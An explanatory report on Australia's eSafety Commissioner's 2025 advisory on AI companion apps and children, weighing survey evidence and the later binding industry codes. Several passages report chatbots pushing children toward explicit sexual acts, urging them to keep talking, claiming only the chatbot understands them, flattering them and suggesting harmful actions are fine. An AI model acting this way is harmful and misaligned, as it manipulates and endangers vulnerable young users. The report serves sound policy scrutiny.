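# The eSafety Commissioner's 2025 advisory on AI companion apps and children

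## What did the eSafety Commissioner publish in February 2025?

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's national regulator for online safety. The title refers both to the office, known as eSafety, and to the person who runs it, who in February 2025 was Julie Inman Grant. The office opened in 2015 and now gets its powers from the Online Safety Act 2021. It takes complaints about cyberbullying of children, abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal material, and it can order companies to remove content. In the year to June 2024 it received 2,693 reports of serious online abuse of a child, 37% more than the year before, according to eSafety's *Senate Estimates opening address*. It also trains teachers and writes advice for families.

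In February 2025, eSafety published advice titled "AI chatbots and companions – risks to children and young people". An AI companion is a chatbot app that simulates a personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. *Talking to machines*, a later paper by eSafety researchers (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), classifies chatbots by how their makers market them. Companions, such as Character.AI, are sold mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, while AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, are sold mainly as tools for tasks, information or learning. The paper adds that the boundary is blurring, because both kinds now remember their users and talk like people, and teenagers may confide in either.

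The document was an advisory to the public, so companies could ignore it without breaking the law. eSafety also had two stronger tools, industry codes and transparency notices. Industry codes are enforceable rules that industry associations draft and eSafety registers. A company that defies a direction to comply with a code risks a civil penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. A transparency notice legally requires a company to report how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's statement of the steps it expects online services to take. By November 2024 eSafety had sent such notices to 30 major services, and the Federal Court had just ruled that X Corp had to answer one even though eSafety had addressed it to Twitter, the company's former entity.

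### The reports from schools

Reports from schools prompted the advisory. In June 2024 someone wrote to the office about students at several high schools who were using "AI games" to have sexual conversations. The students said they were addicted and spent four to five hours a day or more on them. Some were in Year 7, when most Australian children are 12 or 13. The writer asked how to respond when students disclosed this, and how to teach young people about the risks. eSafety (2025) later released the message under freedom of information law, with the writer's name and workplace blacked out.

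Inman Grant gave a similar account to a Senate hearing that November. She told senators that children in upper primary and lower secondary school were starting to spend four to five hours a day on sexualised chatbots, and that eSafety had learned of this two months earlier (Dudley-Nicholson, *Online safety court battles with X cost Aussies $60,000*). In a 2025 National Press Club speech, *Swimming between the digital flags*, she cited this as the reason for the advisory. By then the youngest children were 10. She added that schools had told eSafety that companions were directing children to engage in explicit and harmful sexual acts.

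All of this is second-hand, because children told adults at school, who then told the regulator. It's decent evidence that some children in some schools had a serious problem, but it doesn't show how many. The estimate of four to five hours also seems to have come from the children themselves, and the public has seen no usage logs to support it.

### The date and the text

Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry, part of a database that tracks technology regulation, dates the advisory to 18 February 2025 and is the only source for the exact day. Inman Grant gave only the month in her Press Club speech. The warning was public by 26 February, when the Euroa Gazette, a country newspaper in Victoria, covered it in *Children exposed to chatbots, workarounds* (2025).

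The original wording is harder to establish because eSafety has edited the page since. The version online in August 2026 refers to "early 2025" in the past tense and links to a later advisory in the series, about school photos and deepfakes.

Sources from closer to the time support several parts of the text. eSafety's February 2025 media release covers the dangerous subjects, the addictive design and the demand on industry, and Digital Policy Alert summarises the passage on the law. An undated church newsletter, NCCA's *New from the eSafety Commissioner*, gives the definition of a companion almost word for word and introduces the advisory as the first of an ongoing series. eSafety's *AI companions information sheet educators*, from July 2025, repeats the warnings about sexual abuse, bullying and spending in nearly the same words. For the rest, including the named characters and most of the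 tips for parents, this report relies on the 2026 version, some of which may have been written after February 2025.

### What eSafety said about the apps

eSafety defines AI companions in the advisory as chatbot apps that simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation, in text or speech, and that adapt to what the user puts in. This definition is wider than the one its researchers adopted in 2026. It takes in personalised tutors, fitness coaches and travel planners as well as the apps that companies market for friendship and romance. The warnings that follow are nearly all about friendship and romance, and it's hard to see how most of them would apply to a travel planner.

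According to eSafety, there were more than 100 AI companions by early 2025, including character.ai, Replika and talkie.ai. Many are free to start using, advertise on mainstream platforms and look appealing to young users. Many also have no effective way to enforce their own age limits.

Some of the apps allow sexually explicit conversation, particularly for premium subscribers. Users can often make a companion's personality highly inappropriate, and eSafety says the app itself may steer them towards this. It gives the examples of characters called "the naughty classmate", "the stepmother" and "the teacher". Two of these are adults with authority over a child, which is relevant to eSafety's later discussion of grooming.

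eSafety then turns to use. Recent reports, it says, indicate that some children talk to chatbots for hours a day and that the talk often crosses into sex and self-harm. Developers have not generally built chatbots to handle those subjects in a supportive, age-appropriate and evidence-based way, so the replies may do harm.

### The six risks

eSafety makes two general claims before the list. The first is that developers often build these chatbots to keep the conversation going, which can feel "addictive" and lead to overuse. The second is that children are still developing the critical thinking they would need to notice that a computer program is misguiding or manipulating them. eSafety considers the risk even greater for children who struggle with social cues, emotional regulation or impulse control.

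The first risk on the list is exposure to dangerous concepts. A child can ask a chatbot about anything and may get inaccurate or dangerous advice about sex, drugs, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. eSafety also worries about repeated bad answers. Nobody moderates the conversation, so the child can go deeper into it, and the replies may encourage or reinforce harmful thoughts the child already has.

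eSafety next describes a loop of dependency and social withdrawal. Heavy use may overstimulate the brain's reward pathways, which makes it hard to stop. The child then spends less time with other people, or comes to find them difficult and unsatisfying by comparison. The resulting loneliness and low self-esteem send the child back to the chatbot. eSafety names no study for any of these steps. The loop could also start with a child who was lonely before using the app, in which case heavy use would be partly a symptom. eSafety partly acknowledges this elsewhere in the advisory, where it lists loneliness among the triggers for relying on a companion.

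The third risk is unhealthy attitudes to relationships. A companion has no boundaries, and nothing happens to a user who behaves badly towards it. A child who is still learning about respect and consent may then treat people the same way, in friendships as well as sexual relationships. Inman Grant had made the same point to the Senate, saying that sexual chatbots "are not going to have the same reactions" as humans, according to Dudley-Nicholson's report of her evidence.

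Companion chatbots can make children more vulnerable to sexual abuse by other people. Long exposure to highly sexualised conversation can weaken a child's sense of what is safe and normal, particularly with adults the child doesn't know, which makes it easier for a predator to groom the child online or in person. eSafety's July 2025 sheet for educators adds that people can use the image generators in some companion apps to make fake sexual pictures of classmates.

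eSafety uses the bullying heading to warn that children who turn to a companion after bad social experiences, or because they find people hard to deal with, may be bullied, or bullied more, if others find out. The heading does not refer to bullying by the chatbot.

The last risk is financial exploitation. Subscription apps often use manipulative design to prompt impulsive purchases, and a child attached to a companion may overspend on "exclusive" features. eSafety also says that explicit chat tends to require a premium subscription, so the same payment could expose a child to two of the six risks.

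These six hypotheses vary quite a lot in strength. Anyone can check the first by opening an app and asking it about self-harm. The second and third concern how children develop over months or years, so an observer can't check them that way, and eSafety almost always words them with "may".

### What eSafety asked of companies and parents

eSafety recommended that companies follow Safety by Design, its principle that developers should build safety into a product from the start rather than add it after someone has been harmed. It also wrote that the online sexualisation of children, and children's exposure to restricted content such as pornography, are illegal in Australia. It said it would use its existing powers under the Online Safety Act to hold the industry to its obligations, and named the industry codes and standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The advisory created no new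 duties, but industry was already drafting the codes that would later cover AI companions.

Most of the practical advice is for parents, carers and teachers. eSafety takes up a worry that some of them have, that raising the subject could make a child curious instead of cautious, and replies that avoiding the conversation is not the answer. It suggests asking children what they do online and telling them that they will get help even if they think they have done something wrong. Parents should explain how a real relationship differs from an artificial one. They should also explain that overuse can overstimulate the brain's reward pathways and create a reliance like other problematic dependencies. (The "may" in the account of the second risk has become "can" by the time parents are to pass it on.)

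For a child who already uses a companion heavily, eSafety recommends that parents help the child regain control by gradually cutting the time spent on the app. It doesn't tell parents to delete the app or confiscate the phone, and it doesn't explain why, but the advice fits its description of dependency, in which a companion may have taken the place of other company. It also suggests that parents look for triggers such as loneliness, boredom and stress, and encourage friendships, hobbies and exercise, which fits the same description. The advisory includes breathing and grounding exercises for managing urges and a list of counselling services. It also covers parental controls on devices, app stores and search engines, and warns that some websites pose as educational AI tools and may show adult advertising.

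eSafety sets no minimum age for using a companion and no number of hours that counts as too many. A parent who wanted a rule would not find one.

### The media release

The accompanying release, eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, is blunter. It opens by stating outright that children are using AI-driven chatbots "for hours daily", whereas the advisory, at least in its 2026 version, cites reports indicating that some children do. Inman Grant also made a broader criticism, saying that most AI-driven chatbots were not designed with safety in mind, which on its face covers assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companions.

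The release also announced that the advisory was the first in a series, Online Safety Advisories, which would give parents, carers, educators and policymakers fast, expert-driven accounts of emerging risks.

Its main addition was Inman Grant's argument that the burden of online safety must not fall solely on parents and individuals, though she called education and awareness critical. She said parents could not monitor every digital interaction, and that the companies profiting from the technology had to build safety in from the start and treat this as an immediate priority. This was a somewhat awkward argument to make when launching a document that consists largely of things for parents to do. Inman Grant acknowledged as much when she offered the advice as help for families "in the meantime".

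### The death of Sewell Setzer

In the advisory, eSafety links self-harm to heavy and problematic use of services that companies didn't design with safety in mind. Its example is an American boy who died by suicide at 14. His is the only death the advisory mentions, and it doesn't name him. The details fit Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, who died in February 2024.

Setzer started using Character.AI in 2023, about ten months before his death. His mother, Megan Garcia, later found many messages between him and a chatbot, some romantic and some explicit. Women's Agenda's *Ban social media but drop ‘mandatory guardrails’ on AI?* reports that in one message the chatbot told him to "come home to me". Garcia has compared the app to a predator or a stranger in the house.

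In October 2024 she filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the app, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. She sued about a month before Inman Grant gave evidence to the Senate and four months before the advisory. When eSafety published the advisory, the "link" was still her claim in a case that had barely begun.

The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In her Press Club speech, Inman Grant welcomed the judge's rejection of that argument, but the ruling was more limited than her summary suggests. The judge ruled in May 2025 on a motion to dismiss, before the court had heard evidence about the death, and declined to treat the output as speech only at that stage. Garcia's case could continue, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. No court has decided whether the chatbot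 caused or contributed to Setzer's death.

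## How was the advisory received, and does the evidence support it?

Early coverage mostly repeated the media release that eSafety (2025) sent to newsrooms through Medianet, a distribution service. Trade publications ran it with light edits. EducationHQ, a news site for teachers, kept most of the release in its original order and changed "said" to "says". It quoted only Inman Grant, with no response from a company, a researcher or a young person. Comms Room's *eSafety warns AI chatbots expose children to harmful content*, aimed at people who work in communications, opened by repeating the release's unqualified claim that children were spending hours a day on chatbots.

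The NCCA newsletter gave church readers a calmer version, pointing them to the advice without mentioning hours of use. eSafety reused the advisory's opening almost word for word to promote *Understanding AI Companions*, a 45-minute webinar for parents, and still listed the advisory in its webinar material in April 2026 (eSafety, 2026).

Inman Grant's speech to the National Press Club on 24 June 2025 brought the warning to a bigger audience, but it shared attention with other subjects. Rintoul (2025), in *Australia’s eSafety commissioner takes fight against harmful online behaviour*, opened with deepfakes in schools. Tama Leaver, an academic who studies the internet, led with the ban in *Why the eSafety boss wants YouTube included in the social media ban*, although the introduction added that AI "raises even more concerns for kids". At least one researcher therefore took up the subject, broadly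 on eSafety's side.

### How many children use AI companions?

None of this coverage tested the warning. The best evidence on scale came a year later from eSafety's own researchers. Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They recruited the children through their parents from a commercial online panel and used quotas and weights to match the population on age, gender, location and several other traits.

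In the survey, 8% of children had ever used an AI companion, most often Character.AI, and 4% had used one in the past four weeks. Far more had used an AI assistant (78%), and 70% had used ChatGPT. The table applies the survey's percentages to the roughly 2.5 million Australians in this age group.

| What children had done | Share of all children aged 10 to 17 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Used an assistant or a companion | 79% | 2 million |
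| Used either kind for personal or social reasons | 43% (54% of users) | 1.1 million |
| Used either kind daily or more | 16% (20% of users) | 400,000 |
| Ever used a companion | 8% | 200,000 |
| Used a companion in the past four weeks | 4% | 100,000 |

If 78% had used an assistant chatbot, 8% a companion chatbot and 79% at least one of the two, then about seven in eight companion users had also used an assistant.

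Given these numbers, a warning centred on companion apps looks too narrow. About 975,000 children, half of those who had used an assistant, had used it for something personal or social. Among companion users, about 90,000, or 45%, had done so. For every child using a companion this way, about ten were using an assistant such as ChatGPT. A parent who read the advisory and found neither Character.AI nor Replika on their child's phone might have decided there was nothing to talk about.

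"Personal" is a broad category, though. It includes asking about physical health, which 33% of users had done, and a 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT about a sore knee isn't using it as a companion. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, from earlier in 2026, went further and called these uses "companion-type purposes". A stricter count would include only the 22% of users who had chatted about their feelings or problems, or the 17% who had hung out with a chatbot a bit like a friend. Those are about 430,000 and 340,000 children, both well above the 200,000 who had ever opened a companion app.

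There is still a case for a separate warning about companions, because children use them differently from assistants and some groups of children are more likely to use them. Herbert and colleagues found that 43% of companion users (a base of only 77 children) had used one socially, for example to role play, flirt or talk about their interests, against 28% of assistant users. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, against 7% of children without a disability. Among gay, bisexual, questioning or otherwise sexually diverse teenagers, a group of only 96, the figure was 27%, against 8% of straight teenagers. eSafety had warned that the risk was greater for children who struggle with social cues or emotional regulation. The survey didn't measure those traits directly, but it suggests that some of the more vulnerable children are also more likely to use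 these apps.

eSafety's own emphasis changed during 2026. In March, when it released the first survey figures, Inman Grant spoke of companions "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds", according to eSafety. By August the full results were out, and the accompanying release, eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, described AI as a normal part of growing up. It said that "relatively few" children used dedicated companions, while many used mainstream assistants in similar ways. Both releases drew on the same survey. The March one also announced findings about the conduct of four companion companies, which may explain some of the difference in tone.

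The 8% could be too low. The survey reached children through their parents, and only 43% of the parents of companion users knew that their child had used one. Some children may have wanted to hide their use from their parents, as Herbert and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also used an online panel, which isn't a random sample. Even with a random sample of this size, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 170,000 to 230,000 companion users. And because the survey took place in early 2026, it doesn't measure how many children were using companions when eSafety issued the warning.

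### Why did Gallup find 33%?

Other surveys have produced much higher numbers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including Australia. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, about four times eSafety's figure. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, put the figure at more than a third in its survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries.

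Gallup's respondents were older, but age probably explains only part of the gap. In the Australian survey, companion use was 6% among children aged 10 to 12, 10% among those aged 13 to 15, and 9% among those aged 16 and 17. Age could account for a figure of 33% only if use jumped in the late teens or early twenties. Some increase at 18 is plausible, since six of the companion apps that the Australian children named are restricted to adults by their terms of use.

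Daily use also varies widely by country. Gault reports that 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. The 33% figure combines all 16 countries, so the Australian share could be well below it.

The difference in definitions probably matters most. eSafety's researchers counted children who used apps sold as companions, whereas Gallup classified people by how they used AI, so a teenager who treats ChatGPT as a friend is a companion user to Gallup but an assistant user to eSafety. In the Australian data, the share of all children who use AI companions is 8% if a companion means a dedicated app, about 13% if it means any chatbot they hang out with like a friend, and 43% if it includes any personal or social use. Gallup's 33% falls within that range.

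A broad definition gives a high figure for adults too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) put the share of American adult internet users with significant emotional or social interactions with AI at 27%. So the 33% suggests that many young people find companionship in products that aren't sold as companions, as the Australian survey also found. It doesn't show that eSafety missed three-quarters of Australia's companion users.

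### Do children spend five hours a day with companions?

The claim about hours changed as people retold it. In the June 2024 message, the figure of four to five hours a day referred to high school students, some in Year 7. A year later, in her Press Club speech, Inman Grant applied a similar figure to children as young as 10, though only "in some instances".

When eSafety announced new industry codes in September 2025, it quoted her describing these as "anecdotal reports", which is an accurate description. The same month, Cyber Daily's *‘Clear and present’ danger* (2025) cited an ABC News interview in which she said that children aged 10 and 11 were spending up to six hours a day with chatbots, most of them sexualised. Cyber Daily wrote that schools "have found" this, which suggests that someone had measured it.

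Over about fifteen months, the youngest reported age fell from around 12 to 10, and the longest reported time rose to six hours. New reports from schools could explain both changes. Inman Grant told the Senate in November 2024 that eSafety had learned of the problem two months earlier. That doesn't fit a message from June, so the office had probably heard from more than one school. But every version of the account is second-hand.

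Herbert and colleagues didn't test the claim, because they asked children how often they used chatbots but not how long they spent on them. Answers ranged from "every few minutes" to once a week or less. The 20% of users who reported at least daily use would include a child who asks ChatGPT one homework question every evening. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) wrongly described one in five users as having daily interactions for advice about health, feelings and life challenges, when the 20% covers use for any purpose.

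Even if the researchers had asked about hours, the answers might not have settled the matter, because only about 78 children in the sample had used a companion in the past four weeks. If one in twenty of them spent five hours a day on it, the sample would have included about four such children. The researchers also asked only teenagers about sexual chat, so they have no figure for the 10- to 12-year-olds in Inman Grant's later accounts.

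The survey limits how common the problem could be, since 94% of children aged 10 to 12 said they had never used an AI companion. The other 6% would be nearly 60,000 children nationally, which could easily include serious cases in particular schools. The survey doesn't support the unqualified claim of "for hours daily" in eSafety's release.

### How often do chatbots expose children to harm?

eSafety's warning about harmful content has firmer support. One in five children who had used an assistant or companion (20%) told Herbert and colleagues about at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction:

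| Type of interaction | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 13% |
| Hateful remarks about a group of people | 9% |
| Harmful advice | 6% |
| Bullying or hate aimed at the child | 6% |
| Nude images, sexual images or sexual chat (teenagers only) | 7% |

Harmful advice is the closest match to the first risk in the advisory. Six percent of users, or nearly 120,000 children, reported it, including the 4% whose chatbot suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. The question was broad, so it could cover anything from encouragement of self-harm to a bad diet tip.

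Teenage users reported less sexual contact with AI than the advisory might lead a reader to expect. Of these users, 4% had chatted with an AI about kissing or sex and 3% had received a sexual image or video. The researchers don't know how many had asked for it, and they note that exploring sexuality is a normal part of growing up. The true figures could be higher, because children may have been reluctant to admit this in a survey that came through a parent.

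These results don't show whether companions are worse than assistants, because the researchers asked about both together. Assistant users outnumber companion users by almost ten to one. Even if every companion user had reported an incident, they would account for only about half of the total, so many of the incidents must have involved ordinary assistants.

The survey also has no results on some of the advisory's six risks, namely overspending, grooming by other people, and bullying by classmates who find out about a companion. But it found a problem that eSafety had not listed, which is that users share private information with chatbots. Of the users surveyed, 32% had given a chatbot personal or sensitive information, not counting anything entered to register, 20% had shared photos of themselves or their friends, and 12% had shared things they had told nobody else.

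### Do companions cause dependence and loneliness?

eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions* gives no reference for its most ambitious claim, the loop of dependency and withdrawal. Testing the part about the brain's reward pathways would require brain measurements. Researchers could test the rest by following children over time to see whether those who start using companions become lonelier than similar children who don't. The eSafety and Gallup surveys didn't measure the brain or follow children over time.

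They do offer some evidence on separate steps of the loop. Some children had noticed the pressure to keep talking that eSafety warned about. In the survey by Herbert and colleagues, 8% of users said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said one had suggested that only it really understood them, and 4% said one had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it. These answers don't show that the children gave in to the pressure or found it hard to stop later.

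Loneliness and companion use are correlated. People in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault, but Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't determine which came first, or whether something else explained both. For some children the loneliness clearly came first. About 5% of users in the Australian survey said they had used a chatbot for company or to feel less lonely, and about 7% because they found it hard to talk to real people. Herbert and colleagues also cite a 2026 American study by O'Neil and colleagues of children aged 9 to 17. Users in that study who felt lonely or struggled to make friends were especially likely to discuss their feelings with AI, and about one user in ten sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did.

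This pattern fits the advisory's loop, but it would look much the same if companions had no effect on loneliness and lonely children liked them more than other children did.

Gallup's figures count against the most extreme version of the claim, in which an AI companion replaces all other friends. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, about 26% of those surveyed would have had both, which is nearly four in five companion users. Some of them could still be seeing their friends less than they used to, which a single survey would not show.

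Experimental evidence on a related question comes from adults. Herbert and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to agree too readily with their users. Its title says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but dependence there means that people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. That falls well short of the compulsive use eSafety described to parents, and children may not react the same way. The finding does suggest one way a habit could form, and 62% of the Australian users said a chatbot had at some point made them feel reassured or proved right.

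Children also report benefits, which the advisory barely discusses. Most users (85%) said a chatbot had made them feel something positive at least some of the time, while 47% had felt something negative, most often confusion. Much of the positive feeling was about being informed or feeling clever, so it probably came more from help with homework than from friendship. But 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Among users with a disability, 51% had felt this way, though they were also more likely than other children to have felt something negative (54% against 45%). Telling these children only about the dangers would leave out much of why they use chatbots.

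## How did the warning become part of binding industry codes?

eSafety started work on the codes before it issued the warning. On 1 July 2024, more than seven months before the advisory, it asked five industry associations to draft enforceable rules to keep children away from pornography, self-harm material and other content restricted to adults. The result was the nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, known during drafting as the Phase 2 Codes. The official chronology, eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, doesn't mention the advisory.

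### Did the advisory influence the drafts?

The July request was part of an older plan. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) dates the start of the work to September 2021. The first phase dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content, and the second with material that adults may legally see. eSafety received the message about Year 7 students using "AI games" only weeks before the request, so the message probably didn't prompt it.

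The five associations represent companies such as Apple, Google, Meta, Telstra, Samsung and Roblox. None of the members eSafety gives as examples mainly makes companion apps, so other companies seem to have written the rules that companion app makers must follow.

The associations consulted the public in October and November 2024. In December eSafety gave them more time because the government had introduced its minimum age for social media. They submitted seven drafts on 28 February 2025, according to eSafety's *Industry submits draft Codes to protect children from high-impact content* (2025), and an eighth, for app stores, on 27 March. The advisory had come out only ten days before the first seven drafts were submitted, which left hardly any time to revise them in response.

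The warning could have influenced later versions of the codes. In April Inman Grant told the associations that the drafts did not have enough safeguards. According to eSafety, one of her objections was that they did too little about chatbots and companions that simulate sexual interactions with children. The associations sent revised drafts on 20 May. In June eSafety objected again because the measures for companion chatbots did not cover companions built into social media or "relevant electronic services", a legal category that includes messaging, online games and dating. The associations submitted final drafts on 4 July, and eSafety registered the last six codes on 9 September. Most of their duties began on 9 March 2026.

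The June objection implies that the May drafts already covered companion chatbots somewhere, most likely as stand-alone apps. The final social media code has a table of ten measures for companion features, so eSafety seems to have got the change it wanted. However, the account of what the early drafts lacked comes from eSafety, which had an interest in showing that its objections improved them. In *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025), the associations called the outcome "a significant step forward".

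The advisory and the objections probably came from the same concern within eSafety. When eSafety registered the final codes, Inman Grant justified the chatbot measures partly by repeating the advisory's points about how easily children could find and use the apps. eSafety also had a much stronger way to influence industry than publishing advice. It could refuse to register an inadequate draft code and write a binding standard itself, so the associations had to satisfy eSafety whether or not parents read the advisory.

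### How do the risk tiers work?

eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2025) requires a company with an AI companion feature to rate the risk that Australian children will use it to generate five kinds of material:

- online pornography
- high impact sexually explicit material
- self-harm material
- high impact violence material
- violence instruction material.

eSafety's overview defines online pornography as sexually explicit images or video, so explicit text chat presumably belongs in the second category. The overview also groups suicide and disordered eating with self-harm.

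If the risk is high, the feature is in Tier 1 for that material. Where "technically feasible and reasonably practicable", the company must then use age assurance and block children from using the feature or generating the material. It must also keep testing whether the checks work.

A moderate risk puts the feature in Tier 2, where the company must either use the same age checks or prevent the feature from producing the material. If it chooses prevention, it must also regularly test its models and promptly fix any problems it finds. A low risk puts the feature in Tier 3, where none of the chatbot measures apply. A feature whose sole or main purpose is to generate one of the five kinds of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

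Companies rate their own risk. They must use qualified people, follow a written method and record their reasons. They must also consider their users' ages, how many Australian children have active accounts and what safety controls are in place. But the code sets no numerical boundary between moderate and high risk, so two companies with similar chatbots could reach different ratings in good faith.

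### A worked example

Suppose a social network adds Pip, an invented companion that chats by text, remembers its users and takes on any personality they choose. Many of the network's users are 16 or 17. The company might rate Pip like this:

| Material | What the company finds | Risk | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Pip can't make images or video | Low | 3 |
| High impact sexually explicit material | Romantic characters readily write explicit text | High | 1 |
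| Self-harm material | Filters stop most of it, but testers sometimes get past them | Moderate | 2 |
| High impact violence material | Horror role play occasionally becomes extreme | Moderate | 2 |
| Violence instruction material | Pip reliably refuses | Low | 3 |

The company could put an age check in front of Pip and keep every child out, which would satisfy the Tier 2 requirements as well. Or it could let everyone use Pip and put the check in front of the explicit chat. It would then have to deal with self-harm and violence separately, through filters or more age checks.

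The company could also stop Pip from writing explicit text for anyone, then redo the risk assessment. The assessment takes safety controls into account, so Pip's rating for sexual risk might fall to moderate or low, in which case Pip would no longer need an age check. A lonely 16-year-old could then talk to Pip for five hours a night without the company breaching any of the code's chatbot measures.

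Tiers 1 and 2 also carry smaller duties. The company must enforce clear terms on restricted material, give users a way to report it, train the staff who handle reports, and tell eSafety about significant changes to the feature. In Tier 1, it must also consider extra protections before making a change likely to increase the risk significantly.

### Stand-alone apps and app stores

The social media code applies to services whose main purpose is to connect people with each other. An app whose users mainly talk to a chatbot falls under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) instead. The designated internet services code is probably more important for younger children, since a separate law bars under-16s from holding accounts on age-restricted social media platforms.

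The five kinds of material and the three tiers are the same, and the main duties are nearly identical. The duties apply to any "high impact generative AI" service, meaning one that lets users produce material with a machine learning model and can generate at least one of the restricted kinds. A note in the code gives companion chatbots as an example, but the definition doesn't depend on how a company markets its product, so an assistant such as ChatGPT could also qualify. This makes the code usefully broader than the advisory, because far more Australian children use assistants than companions for personal conversations.

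However, a service falls outside the definition if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". The definition sets no measurable threshold for that term. A companion app excluded in this way would normally come under the general rules for websites and apps, which require a risk assessment only for pornography and self-harm material.

The code also covers material that an app provides but doesn't generate, such as a library of explicit images. If there is a high risk of children seeing pornography or self-harm material this way, the app needs age assurance for that material too.

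In March 2026, Inman Grant said the codes require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety. The counselling measure for stand-alone apps is narrower. A Tier 1 app must have a place for safety information, including how to contact counselling services. The code lists pop-up notices as one way to draw attention to this information, but that guidance isn't binding. No chatbot measure requires the app to offer the information when a child mentions suicide.

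By 9 September 2026, app stores also had to apply age assurance before letting anyone download or buy an app rated 18+, and they must ensure that apps have appropriate ratings. The check depends on the store's rating, so if a companion app's terms limit it to adults but its rating is lower, a child could download it without this check until someone corrected the rating. A child could also bypass the store by using the companion's website.

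### Which of the advisory's risks do the codes cover?

The chatbot measures in the two codes match the advisory's six risks unevenly:

| Risk in the advisory | What the chatbot measures address |
|---|---|
| Dangerous concepts | Self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, but not bad advice about drugs or sex |
| Dependency and social withdrawal | Nothing directly |
| Unhealthy attitudes to relationships | Sexually explicit material only |
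| Greater vulnerability to sexual abuse | Sexually explicit material only |
| Bullying | Nothing directly |
| Financial exploitation | Nothing directly |

The codes go further on violence than the advisory's list does, and two of the five categories cover it. But the chatbot measures in these two codes do not limit time, require breaks, or prohibit a companion from pleading with a child to stay or pushing a paid upgrade. Other parts of the codes cover simulated gambling, which eSafety distinguishes from online gambling and from loot boxes, the randomised purchases in video games.

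The gap comes from the law behind the codes. The Online Safety Act provides for codes about illegal and restricted "material", which the regulator defines by reference to Australia's classification system for films, games and publications. That works for a sexually explicit message but not for dependence, which develops over months through messages that could each be suitable for a ten-year-old.

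Australia already had a social media age limit, which eSafety's overview says was introduced partly because of design that keeps children online for longer. But that law doesn't obviously cover a chatbot app that doesn't connect users with each other. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that emotional dependence came up again in the Digital Duty of Care Bill.

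Age checks can still reduce the other risks. An app that keeps children out altogether protects them from becoming dependent on it or overspending on it, even though the code requires the check for a different reason.

### What are the objections to age assurance?

Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, raised privacy and security concerns during the 2024 consultation. Its *Submission* (2024) accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in safer services, but called for this to be balanced appropriately against people's rights. The privacy concerns are particularly serious for companion apps, because users may tell them things they would not want connected to their name.

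eSafety's reply is that companies can choose among several methods. Its overview lists photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity wallets, confirmation by a parent, and AI that estimates age from other data. No single method is compulsory, so a company can comply without asking for government ID. It must also consider whether a check complies with privacy law and whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety benefit. Australia's privacy regulator can act against companies that mishandle personal data.

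This answers the fear of compulsory ID better than the wider privacy objection. A face scan is also personal information, and eSafety says only that "many" of the services are subject to the Privacy Act. The Tier 2 choice protects privacy better, since a company that makes its chatbot safe for everyone doesn't need to collect age data.

Age checks may also restrict free expression. Adults may avoid lawful conversations if they have to prove their age first, and teenagers may lose access to harmless ones. eSafety responds that the terms common to all the codes recognise freedom of expression, and that the codes are not meant to restrict young people's access to services. It argues that children's rights to participate and to be safe reinforce each other.

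That is convincing where a company filters out explicit material and leaves the rest of the chatbot open. It's less convincing in Tier 1, where a company may close the whole feature to children, which some companies will probably find simpler. A 17-year-old who used a companion to practise difficult conversations would then lose that use along with the sexual content.

eSafety concedes that asking users to state their age does not work as an age check. Its research found that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 were using social media, although most services had a minimum age of 13. eSafety says the codes require companies to use better methods, consider their accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and keep monitoring the results. It also observed a trial of age assurance technology, which it says informed its view of what is feasible.

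The age checks don't stop a child from borrowing a parent's unlocked phone. One accepted method, confirmation by a parent, also relies on the parent being honest and knowing what the app does. A company that ignores the codes won't check anyone's age unless eSafety can force it to.

### Has eSafety enforced the codes against chatbots?

A company that breaches a code faces the maximum penalty of A$49.5 million only if it then defies a direction to comply. By July 2026, when eSafety sued the messaging service Telegram under related rules on terrorist material, it was giving the maximum for codes and standards as A$54.6 million. It didn't explain the increase, which may reflect the indexing of fines to inflation.

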